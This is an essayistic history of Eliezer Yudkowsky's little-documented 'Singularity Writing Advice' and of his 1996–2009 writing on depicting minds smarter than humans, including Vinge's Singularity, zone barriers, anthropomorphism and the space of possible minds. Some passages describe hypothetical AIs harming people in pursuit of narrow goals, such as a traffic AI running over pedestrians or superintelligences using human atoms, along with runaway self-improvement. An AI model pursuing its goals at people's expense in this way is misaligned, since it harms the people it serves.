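# Yudkowsky's "Singularity Writing Advice" and his work on depicting minds smarter than human

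## What the guide was and what is known of it

"Singularity Writing Advice" is a short guide to writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American artificial intelligence researcher. Between 1996 and 2026, Yudkowsky wrote a good deal about how to describe minds smarter than human without making them human. There is little evidence about the guide, and it is doubtful that it had anything to do with this work, although its title suggests advice on portraying the far future.

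Before co-founding the Singularity Institute in July 2000, Yudkowsky posted web pages about the Singularity in his own time and argued about it on mailing lists. He was twenty when he co-founded the Institute, going by the birth date of September 1979 in the EA Forum's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. The Institute is a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its *Strategic Plan* (2011) reports a yearly conference of about 1,000 people and presents the Institute as a leader in studying how advanced AI would affect the future.

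The Singularity here means the point at which minds smarter than human arise and prediction from past experience fails. This sense comes from the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge, who predicted in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993) that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks. In his early pages Yudkowsky also uses "transhuman" for any mind above the human level, whether an enhanced person or a machine. Anthropomorphism means assuming, without evidence, that a non-human mind has human motives, feelings or ways of thinking. It was an early concern of the Institute. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky analysed how an AI's psychology would probably differ from a person's, and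 how far its designers could choose the differences.

### The record of the guide

Two traces of the guide remain, both on LessWrong, the discussion site that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays. In one, a reader remembers a short writing guide that Yudkowsky wrote for the Institute's use and asks for a link. A reply gives the address of a page titled "Singularity Writing Advice" on the wiki of a website called Accelerating Future, and the reader confirms that it is the right one. The claim that the guide was written for the Institute's use therefore rests on one person's memory, though that person did recognise the page.

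The other trace of the guide is an entry in a reading list. In *Rhetoric for the Good*, Luke Muehlhauser (2011) said he meant to put real effort into his prose, because rationality and the reduction of existential risk needed "their own Voltaire". He listed fourteen books and articles on writing well that he had been rereading, including *The Elements of Style*, *On Writing Well* and *The Chicago Guide to Communicating Science*, with "Singularity Writing Advice" last. He then gave nearly forty recommendations of his own, such as opening with a question, shortening sentences and knowing the audience. The guide's contents can't be inferred from these recommendations, because Muehlhauser drew them from many sources and did not say which came from where. He also credited conversations with Yudkowsky, so even a rule that sounds like Yudkowsky may not come from the guide.

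No copy of the text has come to light, so what it told its readers is unknown.

The other works on Muehlhauser's list suggest that the guide was about writing nonfiction. He was looking for models of how to explain hard subjects to the public, and had just asked LessWrong's readers for the best nonfiction on the site. He does recommend telling stories about characters who take actions, but as a device for essays. A guide for the Institute's use would also presumably be for people writing its articles and web pages. The guide may still have included a paragraph on fiction, but nobody has grounds for presenting it as advice to novelists.

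The title is ambiguous, since "Singularity" could be the subject of the writing or shorthand for the Institute. The guide dates from no later than October 2011, the latest possible date for Muehlhauser's post. If the reader's memory is right, it dates from no earlier than July 2000, when the Institute was founded, unless Yudkowsky reused something older.

An earlier document slightly complicates the question of the guide's readership. *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999) announced a mailing list for people who wanted to bring the Singularity about, and Yudkowsky included science-fiction authors among the members he hoped to attract. He grouped them with webmasters as popularizers, who might explain the Singularity as a real prospect and could learn from researchers how to present "accurate information to the public".

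### The advice of 2000

Yudkowsky did leave dated advice on the same task. On 1 January 2000 he made *The Plan to Singularity* public. It set out how to reach smarter-than-human AI by 2010 through a seed AI, a program able to understand and improve its own design. According to the announcement, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000), section 3.3, "Memetics strategy", took up about 36 of the plan's 403 kilobytes. Memetics treats ideas as things that copy themselves from one mind to another, and the section is about how to spread the idea of the Singularity. A day later Yudkowsky condensed it into ten commandments in mock-biblical English, *Memetics: The 10 Suggestions* (2000), for people writing articles or giving interviews.

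At first, Yudkowsky wanted to reach only a few people. He needed founders, funders, writers and very good programmers. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) estimated that it took at least a thousand actual readers to produce one person who would help, or perhaps a hundred if the audience was already comfortable with advanced technology. He named four publications to aim for, two of which, *Analog* and *F&SF*, were science-fiction magazines. The general public could wait, and he thought that if the project could reach the Singularity without becoming a political issue, it probably should.

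Much of section 3.3 deals with a conflict familiar to popularizers of science. Scientists are trained to include every objection and caveat, but a magazine has no room for them, and in this case the full story might also frighten people badly. Yet by the strict standards of journalism, telling only the attractive part would be a form of lying. Yudkowsky's solution was the web link, which was still fairly new in print in 2000. A "first-step document" is a magazine article, a television interview or any page that outsiders link to, and most of its audience has never heard of the Singularity. It gives interested readers the address of a "second-step document", which can be stranger and fuller, and from there they can reach everything else on the subject. The caveats go on the later pages. He admitted that he had not yet rewritten his own sites to fit the scheme.

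Yudkowsky thinks a rule he calls "invariance under the whole story" keeps this honest. A writer may leave things out and change the scale and the concrete picture, but the logic and emotion that remain must still hold once the reader knows everything. He gives two tests. Someone who reads the rest should not feel that the first article was a lie, and the writer should not make statements he does not believe or appeal to emotions he does not act on himself.

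His worked example concerns the portrayal of greater minds. A writer believes that the Singularity will bring "Powers", AI-born minds that rebuild the Solar System molecule by molecule, but a beginner would find that alarming. Yudkowsky says the article cannot instead describe a group of benevolent, intelligence-enhanced humans who make scientific advances. That would fail both tests, because the writer does not believe it and the reader will find that out. But the article can stay vague about what form the help would take. Readers will then imagine what they can, and when they learn more, they will attribute their first image to poor visualization rather than deceit.

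The method's weakness is that it works only if the two pictures share a structure. Yudkowsky asserted that they did, with the same benefits, risks and moral character, and that they differed only in how strange they were. But if a machine mind differs from a human one in its motives as well as its power, a reader who has been picturing kindly scientists has the wrong risks in mind as well as the wrong scale. A vague description of a greater mind also makes it easy for the reader to imagine a person. Within about a year, Yudkowsky's own *Creating Friendly AI* was treating the psychology of AI as a separate problem, and he later disavowed much of this early work.

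A reader's "future shock level" is the level of technology that he or she is comfortable with, as opposed to the most extreme thing he or she has heard of. The levels go up to SL4, which includes the Powers. Yudkowsky advised against jumps of more than two levels, because shock strengthens any reaction, including a bad one. For readers at SL1 or SL2, he recommended including nanotechnology (machinery built to atomic precision) and AI, but no Powers. He also recommended discussing how unknowable an enhanced intelligence would be, but leaving out the feedback loop in which smarter minds build still smarter ones. This advice is based on how readers would react, and it does not address whether a writer could depict a mind smarter than human.

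Yudkowsky told technophiles to get over their distrust of emotional appeals, provided they appealed to emotions they acted on themselves. He argued that eternal life and unlimited wealth make poor selling points because the audience has already learned to call them unnatural. He suggested instead offering the healing of the world, the courage to face the unknown, and "the holiness of creating a new mind unmarred by hate". That last phrase is about as close as section 3.3 comes to describing an AI, and it does so by naming a human failing the mind lacks. He wanted the hopeful material to come first to give readers a reason to face the risks, but considered it unethical to use their hope to persuade them that there were no risks.

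Some of the advice clearly comes from Yudkowsky's bad experience of being quoted out of context by a friendly author, and he expected worse from hostile ones. Any sentence may end up in someone else's article without its context, and the rousing last paragraph is the most likely to be used this way. A first-step article therefore has to make sense even when a reader repeats only the highlights, in the wrong order, to a friend.

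### The form letter of 1996

Yudkowsky had tried the same job three years earlier, with fewer scruples. In November 1996 members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, were discussing how to spread their ideas. Yudkowsky, then seventeen, proposed in *Extropian Form Letter* (1996) that they build a common outline for an article or pamphlet to introduce "the untutored" to the Singularity. Different people could then write their own versions, each with their own slant, and publish them in different places. His draft title was "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough". He meant the first words to grab attention, the date to add urgency, and the condition at the end to distinguish it from religious prophecy and what he called tired doomsday memes.

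Fifteen points followed, and he gave his reasons for them in a second message that evening, *Re: Extropian Form Letter* (1996). The piece opens with the doubling of computer power because that is the easiest argument to understand, then gives a definition and a "snappy name". It raises doom early because doom is most people's first reaction, it could be true, and a threat holds attention. The prospect of uploading, moving human minds into computers, follows at once to calm the reader down ("We don't want federal bans on nanotech"). The piece also mentions the danger of runaway self-copying machines, partly because the reader has a right to know. Near the end it presents the Singularity as an "Interim Meaning of Life", on the theory that an idea sticks when older beliefs come to depend on it. It leaves out the word "Extropian", group minds, and unnecessary book citations.

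The cryptographer Hal Finney had objected to much of this. In his reply to the first message (1996), he doubted the date, pointed to the slow progress of AI since the 1950s, and noted that people on the list used "Singularity" in two ways. Some meant a literally infinite rate of progress, and others meant a horizon beyond which earlier people cannot understand what happens. Finney said that on the second meaning, nobody could promise that life afterwards would be more meaningful, because nobody could know. This was a serious objection to a pamphlet meant to make the Singularity attractive, but Yudkowsky declined to take it up. He wrote that the thread was no place for debate and that its only aim was to wrap the idea up so well that it would "infect a majority of the human race" as soon as possible. He wanted comments only on the choice and order of ideas. By 2000 Yudkowsky still cared about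 order, but he had moved the hopeful part to the front, narrowed the audience, and added the rule about not misleading it.

The thread touched on the portrayal of minds only once, by accident. Someone pointed out that in two of Vinge's stories set after the Singularity, the people seem more or less ordinary and only their tools are baffling. Another member suggested that advanced beings might have to look ordinary in front of less advanced cultures, under something like *Star Trek*'s Prime Directive. In a message of 1 December 1996, Yudkowsky attributed this to the author's limits instead. He answered that the real Prime Directive for writing about beings smarter than you are is that "you can't. Vinge can't either," and supported this with quotations from his own essay "Staring into the Singularity". He had already met the same difficulty in his outline, where he noted that intelligence amplification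 was essential to the subject "but hard to convey". To make readers feel the change, he relied on nanotechnology replacing the economy, which a writer can describe without showing anyone thinking.

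## 1983 to 1998: how to write about a mind the author cannot match

Vinge ran into the problem thirty years before Yudkowsky wrote about it. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (*Analog*, March 1966) is about a chimpanzee with a computer interface. He then tried a sequel about the first human with such an interface. John Campbell, the magazine's editor, turned it down and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. Damien Sullivan's *Which Singularity Don't You Want?* (2005), a Usenet post on the word's many meanings, traces the whole idea to that rejection.

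Vinge had extrapolated a technology, as hard science fiction does, and arrived at a mind he could not follow. He concluded that writers should keep supermen offstage, or write about them while they are children, in disguise or senile. He wrote that Mark Twain might have predicted television but a dog never could. In his view, writers could depict the approach to the Singularity but nothing beyond it. Yudkowsky later rephrased the point as Vinge's Law, a rule about characters and their authors. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge's record of his own nonfiction, lists a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* as his first in print on the Singularity.

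In *Technological Singularity*, his 1993 essay with notes added in 2003, Vinge (2013) suggests that science-fiction writers may have been the first to feel the singularity's effects. They used to set their wildest fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations hit "an opaque wall across the future", and even an interplanetary empire seemed to belong to posthumans. In 2003 he added that one could sort space adventures by how each author denies superhuman machines or keeps them away from the plot.

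Vinge also distinguished two ways for a mind to exceed ours. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind running faster. "Strong superhumanity" would differ in kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of dog thoughts would add up to one human insight. He thought many speculations about superintelligence describe only the weak sort.

### Two novels that avoid the problem

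In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge avoids having to depict superhuman thought by leaving the greater minds out. The novel follows a murder investigation among people who have skipped a long stretch of time in stasis fields and emerged on an Earth that humanity has left behind "like an abandoned playground", in the words of The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor*. The novel only implies what happened to everyone else, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity*.

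In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the greater minds still exist, but physics keeps them at a distance. The novel divides the galaxy into "Zones of Thought". Nobody can think in the Unthinking Depths, near the centre. In the Slow Zone, technical progress levels off after a few centuries. A mind can become a Power only at the fringes. The plot follows a search for a "Countermeasure" to an AI Power that has woken after five billion years.

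Vinge believed in the Singularity, as *A Finite Future* (2011) points out, so he had to think hard about how to prevent it in his fiction if he wanted people flying around in spaceships and having adventures. *A Book to Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction* (2017) likewise presents the Zones as his way to avoid a future that would be impossible to describe. The second novel is riskier than the first because its Powers act, and readers can judge them by their effects on lesser beings. Other authors have used similar methods. In Charles Stross's *Accelerando*, for example, still recognizably human characters watch the Singularity from outside.

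### Complete incomprehensibility

Yudkowsky's "Staring into the Singularity" (1996) went further than Vinge. Announcing the essay in *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) described it as an attempt to "forcibly drive home the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". He said it also explained why discussing life after the Singularity was futile.

He quoted the core of the argument in a message to the Extropians list on 3 December. Yudkowsky wrote that smartness is the measure of what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. A mind builds larger structures out of "semantic primitives", the ideas it takes in as single units. In a "Perceptual Transcend", the structures of one generation become the primitives of the next. What was comprehensible becomes obvious in retrospect, and what could be invented becomes obvious. The new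 mind would perceive all human knowledge at once, as a person sees a picture, and would then build with pieces of that size. Human brains could only simulate such thoughts, and doing so would take billions of years of labour.

The Perceptual Transcend is an attempt at strong superhumanity, and it is a better argument than the one that opened a later version of the essay. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quotes that opening, in which computing speed doubles every two years of work. Once AIs do the work, each doubling takes half as long as the one before: two years, one year, six months, three months and so on. The series adds up to four years, after which speed is infinite. But a mind that only gets faster is like Vinge's sped-up dog, which still thinks like a dog. The Perceptual Transcend adds a change in kind, although Yudkowsky admitted that he had invented it in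 about thirty seconds and did not know whether a qualitatively new layer of thought was possible.

If a greater mind were completely incomprehensible, a writer would have no basis for choosing how to portray it. A kindly god, a cold calculator and a blank page would be equally good portrayals. Nobody could object that one of them was too human, because the objection assumes some knowledge of what the mind is like. Yudkowsky departed from the claim of complete incomprehensibility in the same email, arguing that the Powers will be ethical because a mind able to question all its goals would look for one that justifies itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later objected on practical grounds that if nothing about the world after the Singularity is knowable, there is no reason to try to steer towards a good one.

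Bostrom was taking part in a 1998 debate organized by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson reports in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that thirteen of the 34 people he invited commented on Vinge's idea, before two weeks of open argument on the Extropians list. Several objected to the word "unknowable", and Vinge gave some ground. In *Singularity*, a message that Hanson forwarded, Vinge (1998) reduced his claim to two points: superhuman intelligence is plausible within a few years of further progress, and it would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, found it hard to object much to that. The reduced claim is more useful to writers because "less understandable" comes in degrees, so one portrayal can be better than another.

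### What "Singularity Analysis" left knowable

Yudkowsky's own contribution grew into a long web page, *Singularity Analysis* (1998). In it he offered "educated guesses" about life after the Singularity and said he was advocating neither "unknowability" nor "Singularity-worship", but he finished by repeating that the Singularity is beyond our comprehension. The scope of that claim had changed since 1996, and it now covered the internal processes of greater minds but not necessarily their goals.

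Yudkowsky gave two reasons why people would remain unable to understand the inner workings of a smarter mind. He called one the complexity barrier. Sullivan had argued that a person with enough paper and time could simulate any computation, and so could understand anything. Yudkowsky answered that simulating a process is different from understanding it. If a process needs a machine with at least 10^18 states, a brain with 10^14 synapses could follow it one step at a time but could never represent what the whole was doing, just as a dog might learn to push tokens around without understanding the program.

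The other reason, the simplicity barrier, bears more directly on anthropomorphism. Yudkowsky argued that most of human life rests on evolution, everyday physics and game theory (the strategic dealings between agents, from which he derived most of the social emotions). A superintelligence that rebuilt its world from nothing would keep none of them. People who ask how the Singularity will "alter our world" are therefore relying on default assumptions that would no longer have any support. As a test, he proposed that anyone who makes a claim about life after the Singularity must be able to explain it to a blank-slate AI. A writer could apply this test to a draft by asking what in a machine character's construction made it jealous or bored.

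The behaviour humans could observe from outside might be much simpler. Yudkowsky said he might even bet that it would follow a few plain rules, because humanity's fate depended on three questions: whether superintelligences need our atoms or need to be efficient, whether they value humans, and, if they do, whether they would upgrade us by force. If they need atoms and don't value us, we die. If they value us and would not force an upgrade, we live on in simulated worlds until we grow up. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions and said he hadn't "the vaguest idea" of the answers. Even so, each combination gives a different story, and an author can tell any of them without following the greater mind's reasoning.

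### Kasparov with Deep Blue inside

The page's only real attempt to depict a greater mind from the inside came in a reply to Max More, a philosopher and prominent Extropian. More was sure that human-level AI would arrive, but doubted that "drastically superintelligent thinkers" would follow immediately. He noted that humans already have human-level intelligence, and their cognitive scientists have not used it to make themselves smarter. He also argued that a fast mind would still have to wait for experiments and for slower colleagues.

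Yudkowsky thought that "human-level" was the wrong description. A program with every human ability would also keep the abilities of a computer. To show how the two would combine, he imagined merging the chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had beaten him in 1997. At first the join is loose. Kasparov wonders how he could get a queen to a certain square, blinks out for a fraction of a second while a million moves go by, and has his answer. He is still a man with a very quick tool, although the tool is now in his head. (Vinge had recommended human–computer chess teams in 1993, with the computer outside.)

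At a higher level of integration, the machine's work becomes part of Kasparov's perception, so when he looks at a position, he already sees information from a million possibilities. He still considers about a dozen positions, but each is now one of the most plausible futures five moves ahead instead of a possible next move. He takes the same number of conscious steps as before, but each contains far more, a change that thinking faster would never produce by itself.

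Yudkowsky then applied the idea to programming. He said people write code much as they would do geometry without a visual cortex. An AI with a "codic cortex" would perceive a program directly and watch large stretches of it run. He also argued that finer perception can outweigh greater experience. In his example, six billion people who know a trillion words are at a disadvantage against an AI that has heard only a hundred words but has worked out the concept of a letter.

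A writer can use nearly all of this example, because it describes what the greater mind notices and what it no longer has to work out. Its weakness is that Kasparov is still the central character, wondering about things and wanting to place his queen, so a story built on it would feature a person with a strange new sense. The example also doesn't help the author come up with the move after the blink.

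### Yudkowsky's answer to More

The Kasparov example shows that a human-equivalent AI would be powerful, but not that it would keep improving. To address that, Yudkowsky related the AI's computing power, its efficiency in using that power, and its intelligence. A more intelligent AI can improve its own code, which makes it more efficient and therefore more intelligent again. If each gain leads to a smaller one, improvement slows to a stop at a bottleneck, but if each leads to one at least as large, the AI has reached what he called the Transcend Point.

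Yudkowsky expected the main bottleneck to come early. A primitive AI can tune its existing routines but cannot design new ones, and the program EURISKO had already got stuck at this stage. An AI that understood its own architecture could write new abilities for itself, and he thought one with human-level programming skill would be well past the bottleneck. He predicted that AI would stall below the human level, then "snap" sharply upwards and quickly pass it.

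"Max More, as I said, could be right," Yudkowsky wrote, and he added his own argument for More's case. All humans operate at roughly the same level of intelligence, which might mark a universal bottleneck. His "Algernon's Law", that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage, seemed to support this. He answered that brains do not redesign themselves. Genes and a lower-level process wire them, so the human plateau is weak evidence about a system that rewrites its own program. He still allowed that an AI with limited hardware might stay at the human level through two or three doublings of computing power. He set an upper limit of ten years but gave no calculation for it.

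Yudkowsky gave only a thin reply to More's point about experiments and slow colleagues, saying he expected the snap to end at a level where the AI could rapidly build its own infrastructure. During the list debate, he also conceded that his analysis of self-improving AI would be "totally irrelevant" if the Singularity came through enhanced human brains. His later paper on the subject, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, identifies returns on cognitive reinvestment as the key issue. More's question matters to novelists because the answer determines whether there will be a period of slightly superhuman minds, the kind an author has the best chance of portraying.

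### Sixteen zone barriers

If the snap happens, a story with both humans and superintelligences needs a reason why the humans are still there. Yudkowsky called such a reason a zone barrier, after Vinge's Zones, and listed sixteen that he described as "both plausible and science-fictional". They appear below in order of the likelihood he gave them.

| Barrier | How it works | His rating | Resulting story |
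|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Our universe suits superintelligences badly and is easy to escape, so they leave | Moderate probability | *Marooned in Realtime*, perhaps with some toys left behind |
| Life is meaningless | A superintelligence becomes certain that all goals have zero value and goes quiet | Moderate probability | "Who cares?" |
| Mortal/Singularity Compact | Superintelligences give a tiny share of their capacity to the race that made them | Low probability | *Permutation City* |
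| The Archive | People upgrade, but their earlier selves keep running as backups | Low probability | Banks's Culture meets *A Fire Upon the Deep* in *Permutation City* |
| The simulation | Our world is a computer simulation that may not permit a Singularity | Slightly plausible | The simulation ends; its inhabitants may wind up elsewhere |
| Embrace of Tides | Maturing minds prefer strong tidal forces and move towards neutron stars and black holes | Slightly plausible | *Heaven's Reach* |
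| Bottlenecks | Progress stalls a little above the human level | Slightly plausible | *Mother of Storms* |
| Synchronization | All humans upgrade together, and a seed AI takes them a thousand subjective years | Very slightly plausible | *The Gentle Seduction* |
| The Pause | The first owners of advanced nanotechnology confiscate the rest and declare a millennium's holiday | Very slightly plausible | *Aristoi* |
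| Lost souls | Superintelligences use our atoms, but we have immortal souls | Very slightly plausible | Heaven, or wandering without a body |
| Conflicts between Powers | Rival Powers each block the others' plans for Earth | Very slightly plausible | A universe of his own; perhaps the Culture |
| Weird motivations | Superintelligences keep arbitrary goals, perhaps ones humans gave them | Very slightly plausible | A childish fantasy of omnipotence, or incomprehensible magic |
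| Best of all worlds | God or a superintelligence made our world as the lasting fulfilment of the ultimate good | Not plausible | Nothing happens |
| Zones of Thought | Transcendent thought works only at the galaxy's fringes | Not plausible | *A Fire Upon the Deep* |
| Basic upper limit | Intelligence cannot go far beyond ours | Not plausible | *Mother of Storms* |
| In silence and quiet | Wise beings stay nearby but do not interfere | Not plausible | *Mother of Storms* |

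Vinge's two novels are at opposite ends of the list. Yudkowsky admired the "wonderful audacity" of the Zones but could not see them happening outside fiction, while he gave the empty Earth of *Marooned in Realtime* a moderate probability. Sullivan usefully qualifies that rating in a later post, where he reminds readers that the disappearance was a plot device. The ratings are guesses with no calculation behind them, but they suggest an awkward tradeoff for novelists, because in the two most likely cases the greater minds have either left or stopped doing anything.

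The Compact and the Archive are the best of the cases Yudkowsky took at all seriously. In Greg Egan's *Permutation City*, people live as software in simulated worlds, and the Compact explains why superintelligences might support such worlds. They donate a quintillionth of their capacity because one race in a quintillion can check how past superintelligences behaved before it enters its own Singularity. Yudkowsky thought the Archive would probably be the most fun for a human, with "gods to talk to". For writers who want trouble in this paradise, he suggested having the superintelligences that maintain it suddenly leave and everyone else fight over the disintegrating world.

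Yudkowsky openly treated some of his other ideas as plot devices. He made up a rationale for Vinge's Zones in which beings at the galaxy's centre use up a substance that thought requires, so that the Zones are themselves a superintelligence. He took the conflict between Powers from a universe he had invented to get Earth into a cosmic battle, and recommended it for raising the tension, since the gods can intervene, then their gods, then the gods above them.

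Yudkowsky's harshest notes are for authors who introduce a greater-than-human mind and then make it ordinary. He rated bottlenecks "slightly plausible" but in the same entry called them "improbability verging on blasphemy", because the mildly superhuman beings they allow are, in fiction, no smarter than Kimball Kinnison, the hero of E. E. Smith's space operas. He was especially disappointed when an author used a bottleneck to finish a novel that could have ended in Singularity. He called beings held back by an upper limit "humans with pointy brains", after the aliens of *Star Trek*. He also saw a failure of imagination in Powers that practise noninterference like hermits on a mountain. He complained that novels with galactic zones always include a backwater planet of primitive aliens, who bored him next to the Transcendents. Readers who came for the Transcendents can fairly make the same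 complaint, but authors include the primitives because they are able to write them.

The entry on weird motivations reflected Yudkowsky's belief in 1998 that questions of morality are questions of truth, and that a superintelligence would discard any arbitrary goal its makers had given it. He gave an 85 percent chance that there was a point beyond which this was certain, at least for AIs that humans could design. Bostrom argued the opposite in the same debate. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe's matter into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to imagine why anybody would build one.

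## 2001 to 2009: the case against human-like alien minds

When Yudkowsky complained in 1998 about "humans with pointy brains", he did so mostly as a reader, because such characters wasted a good premise. In *Creating Friendly AI* he treated the same mistake as dangerous. He now belonged to an organization that meant to build a superintelligence, and its designers would choose their safeguards according to what they expected to go wrong. Yudkowsky wrote that Hollywood "has trained us to worry about exactly the wrong things". If films had led the designers to expect a resentful slave, they would work on restraining it.

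Yudkowsky's example of the right thing to worry about is an AI that runs a city's traffic and has no other goal. It would be an ordinary traffic controller, but it might start running over pedestrians to keep the cars moving, because it had never considered that this is bad. It would not hate pedestrians or think traffic mattered more than they did.

### Punching an AI in the nose

On the Extropians list in September 2000, Michael Lorrey argued that an AI developed by humans would itself be a product of millions of years of evolution. Yudkowsky replied that it would be the product of beings shaped by evolution, and that one couldn't conclude from this that it would behave like them. *Creating Friendly AI* explains why. Most human drives are complex adaptations, with many parts that had to evolve to work together. Yudkowsky thought they would no more appear in source code by themselves than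 pizza would start growing on palm trees.

Yudkowsky used the example of a punch in the nose, and called hitting back "an incredibly nonobvious solution" for a young AI. When someone hits a human, adrenaline flows and the hands form fists without any decision. A young AI would only notice that something bad had happened to its nose, and might resolve not to stand there next time. Once it knew that humans act for reasons, it might ask whether the punch was necessary, and whether it should punch itself every so often. Before it thought of hitting back, it would have to work out that the human meant to do damage and was aiming at "the AI" rather than at its nose. It would also need to understand that two parties can be opponents, as in chess, and that people throw fewer punches when they expect one in return.

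Yudkowsky argued that humans retaliate by instinct because the instinct evolved long before general intelligence did, and because neurons are slow. They fire only about 200 times a second, so a brain needs its responses ready in advance. A processor that runs two billion steps a second can work out the case for retaliating each time. He guessed that turning the conclusion into a reflex would make an AI between 0.01 and 1 percent faster. But the AI would then sometimes retaliate when doing so damaged its own goals, so it would almost certainly leave the reflex out. He accepted that an AI might hit someone as a means to an end, but denied that it would feel any need to.

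Yudkowsky said the same of selfishness, and found this one of the hardest points for people to accept. He argued that humans evolved self-centred goals because natural selection acts mainly on individuals, whereas a designed mind would have such goals only if somebody added them. If you pointed at a young AI and said "Look at that!", it would turn round to see what you meant. Unlike an altruist who has suppressed their own interests, it would have no such interests to break out later.

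Yudkowsky also gave an evolutionary explanation for self-serving beliefs. He imagined four equally able people who want to be chief of a tribe. One admits that he wants the perks, another modestly promises to do as well as anyone, and a third lies about her abilities. The fourth sincerely overrates himself, and he wins because he can make the best promises and believe them, so he shows no sign of lying. Humans therefore evolved to sincerely overrate themselves. They also evolved to resent low status, because tribal politics helped decide who ate and who mated. A machine has no such evolutionary history, and Yudkowsky guaranteed that even an AI bent on exterminating humanity would not make speeches about how humans had had their time.

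He also listed clichés about AIs in films. Tears and laughter baffle these AIs, but subtler feelings, such as the wish to win an argument, never do, because the AIs already have them. They all behave like emotionally repressed humans, and a good AI that turns evil instantly acquires every negative human emotion. Yudkowsky thought *Terminator 2* was a better film as released, but that its deleted scenes explained the friendly machine better. In the released version, the machine becomes more human just by spending time with people, whereas in the deleted scenes a boy flips the switch that lets it learn and tells it to acquire human behaviour. Yudkowsky did not object to a human trait in a machine if the story explained it.

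Some human-looking behaviour would still appear. An AI among rough equals has reason to form alliances whatever its goals, even if it only wants to build a 200-foot cheesecake, but it would lack the loyalty that makes people stand by a friend when they no longer benefit from it. In a footnote, Yudkowsky also conceded that a fairly stupid AI, if attacked, might find "punch back" in its memories of human literature, or might burst into tears and accuse its attacker of not loving it. He meant this as an example of bad design, but it matters more now that companies train language models on human writing.

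### Boredom as a test case

In *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), Yudkowsky argued that greater intelligence need not bring boredom, even though a mind that learns faster might seem likely to run out of things to learn sooner. He used the Rubik's Cube as an example. Working out how to solve the cube is fun, but solving yet another one is less so. A four-dimensional version would be a completely new problem to a human, but a smarter mind would see it as one it had already solved. Yudkowsky concluded that such minds are easily bored only by human-level problems. Judging by the step from apes to humans, he thought that each rise in intelligence opens up more interesting problems than it uses up, though he admitted that he did not have the mathematics to prove it.

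A mind that can inspect its own workings would find mechanical repetition at the lowest level, which would bore a person who had to carry it out by hand. Yudkowsky argued that a self-modifying mind could switch boredom off for its own circuitry and leave it on for everything else, much as your visual cortex processes images without getting bored. An author who writes a bored god has therefore chosen to build the god that way. Yudkowsky called his discussion "rather shaky" in one respect, because it assumed that the mind would keep part of the human emotional design.

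The page ends with a section called "Sorry, you still can't write a post-Singularity story". Vinge had argued that the author cannot follow the characters. Yudkowsky argues here that readers would not enjoy such a story even if the author got it right, because human emotions are adapted to a hostile universe, and in a safe one nobody may ever get to save a loved one's life.

### What Yudkowsky took back

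Yudkowsky later posted a notice declaring everything he had written in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete. In another version, he told visitors to assume that a different person of the same name had written anything from 2001 or before, and described 2002 and 2003 as "an iffy call". Taken literally, this covers the zone barriers, *Creating Friendly AI* and the page on fun.

The most important belief Yudkowsky dropped was that a superintelligence would discover the right morality for itself. While he held it, he saw no need to give the machine good goals, reasoning that it would find the right answer if there was one, and that if there was none, nothing of value could be lost. He gave this up gradually. In 2001 he was already asking designers to build benevolence in, though he still hoped for a mind that would do right even if all its programmers were wrong, and in 2002 he still left room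 for an objective morality. By 2008, in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, he listed "Eliezer1996" among the people who had mistakenly hoped that an AI left free would become virtuous by itself.

Yudkowsky kept the principle that human traits have particular causes and do not automatically come with intelligence. He first applied it to jealousy and revenge, where it was mainly a reason to write better machine characters. When he later applied it to kindness as well, he lost his reason for expecting a superintelligence to be safe.

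### The space of possible minds

In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), Yudkowsky called "What will Artificial Intelligences be like?" a trick question, because it treats AIs as one kind of thing. He thought the term "AI" was about as informative as a word meaning "anything but a duck". *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) traces the idea of a space of minds to a 1984 paper by the philosopher Aaron Sloman.

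Yudkowsky's map of possible minds puts all humans in a tiny dot, since members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ much in basic design. An ellipse around the dot contains transhuman minds, meaning those that may be much smarter than ours but are still people as we understand people. The posthuman minds that transhumans might grow into lie outside the ellipse, and all other possible minds lie beyond those. The whole map is part of a larger space of optimization processes, which includes natural selection.

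Yudkowsky then estimated the number of mind designs that can be written down in a trillion bits or less. Each bit has two possible values, so there are roughly 2^1,000,000,000,000 such designs, a number about 300 billion digits long. A claim that all of these minds do something has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one does it has that many chances to be true. He therefore advised against saying either that all minds do something or that none do.

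The next day he applied this to persuasion. If hardly anything is true of all minds, there should be no argument that convinces all of them, not even one for being kind to humans. He also gave an argument that does not depend on the number of possible minds being large. If a transistor in a machine outputs +3 volts when the machine accepts some argument, one could build a copy with a little grey man who climbs out of a trapdoor under the transistor at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts. The copy would obey the laws of physics as the original does, but it would reject the argument.

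Yudkowsky thought people resist this conclusion because they imagine a ghost in the machine, a reasonable core that can review its own program and reject it. He argued that there is only the program, and that a mind stripped of every assumption would be a rock. He saw the same mistake in John C. Wright's *Golden Age* trilogy, which he had been enjoying until Wright spent tens of pages of the third book on a morality that must persuade any AI.

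### Possible minds and likely minds

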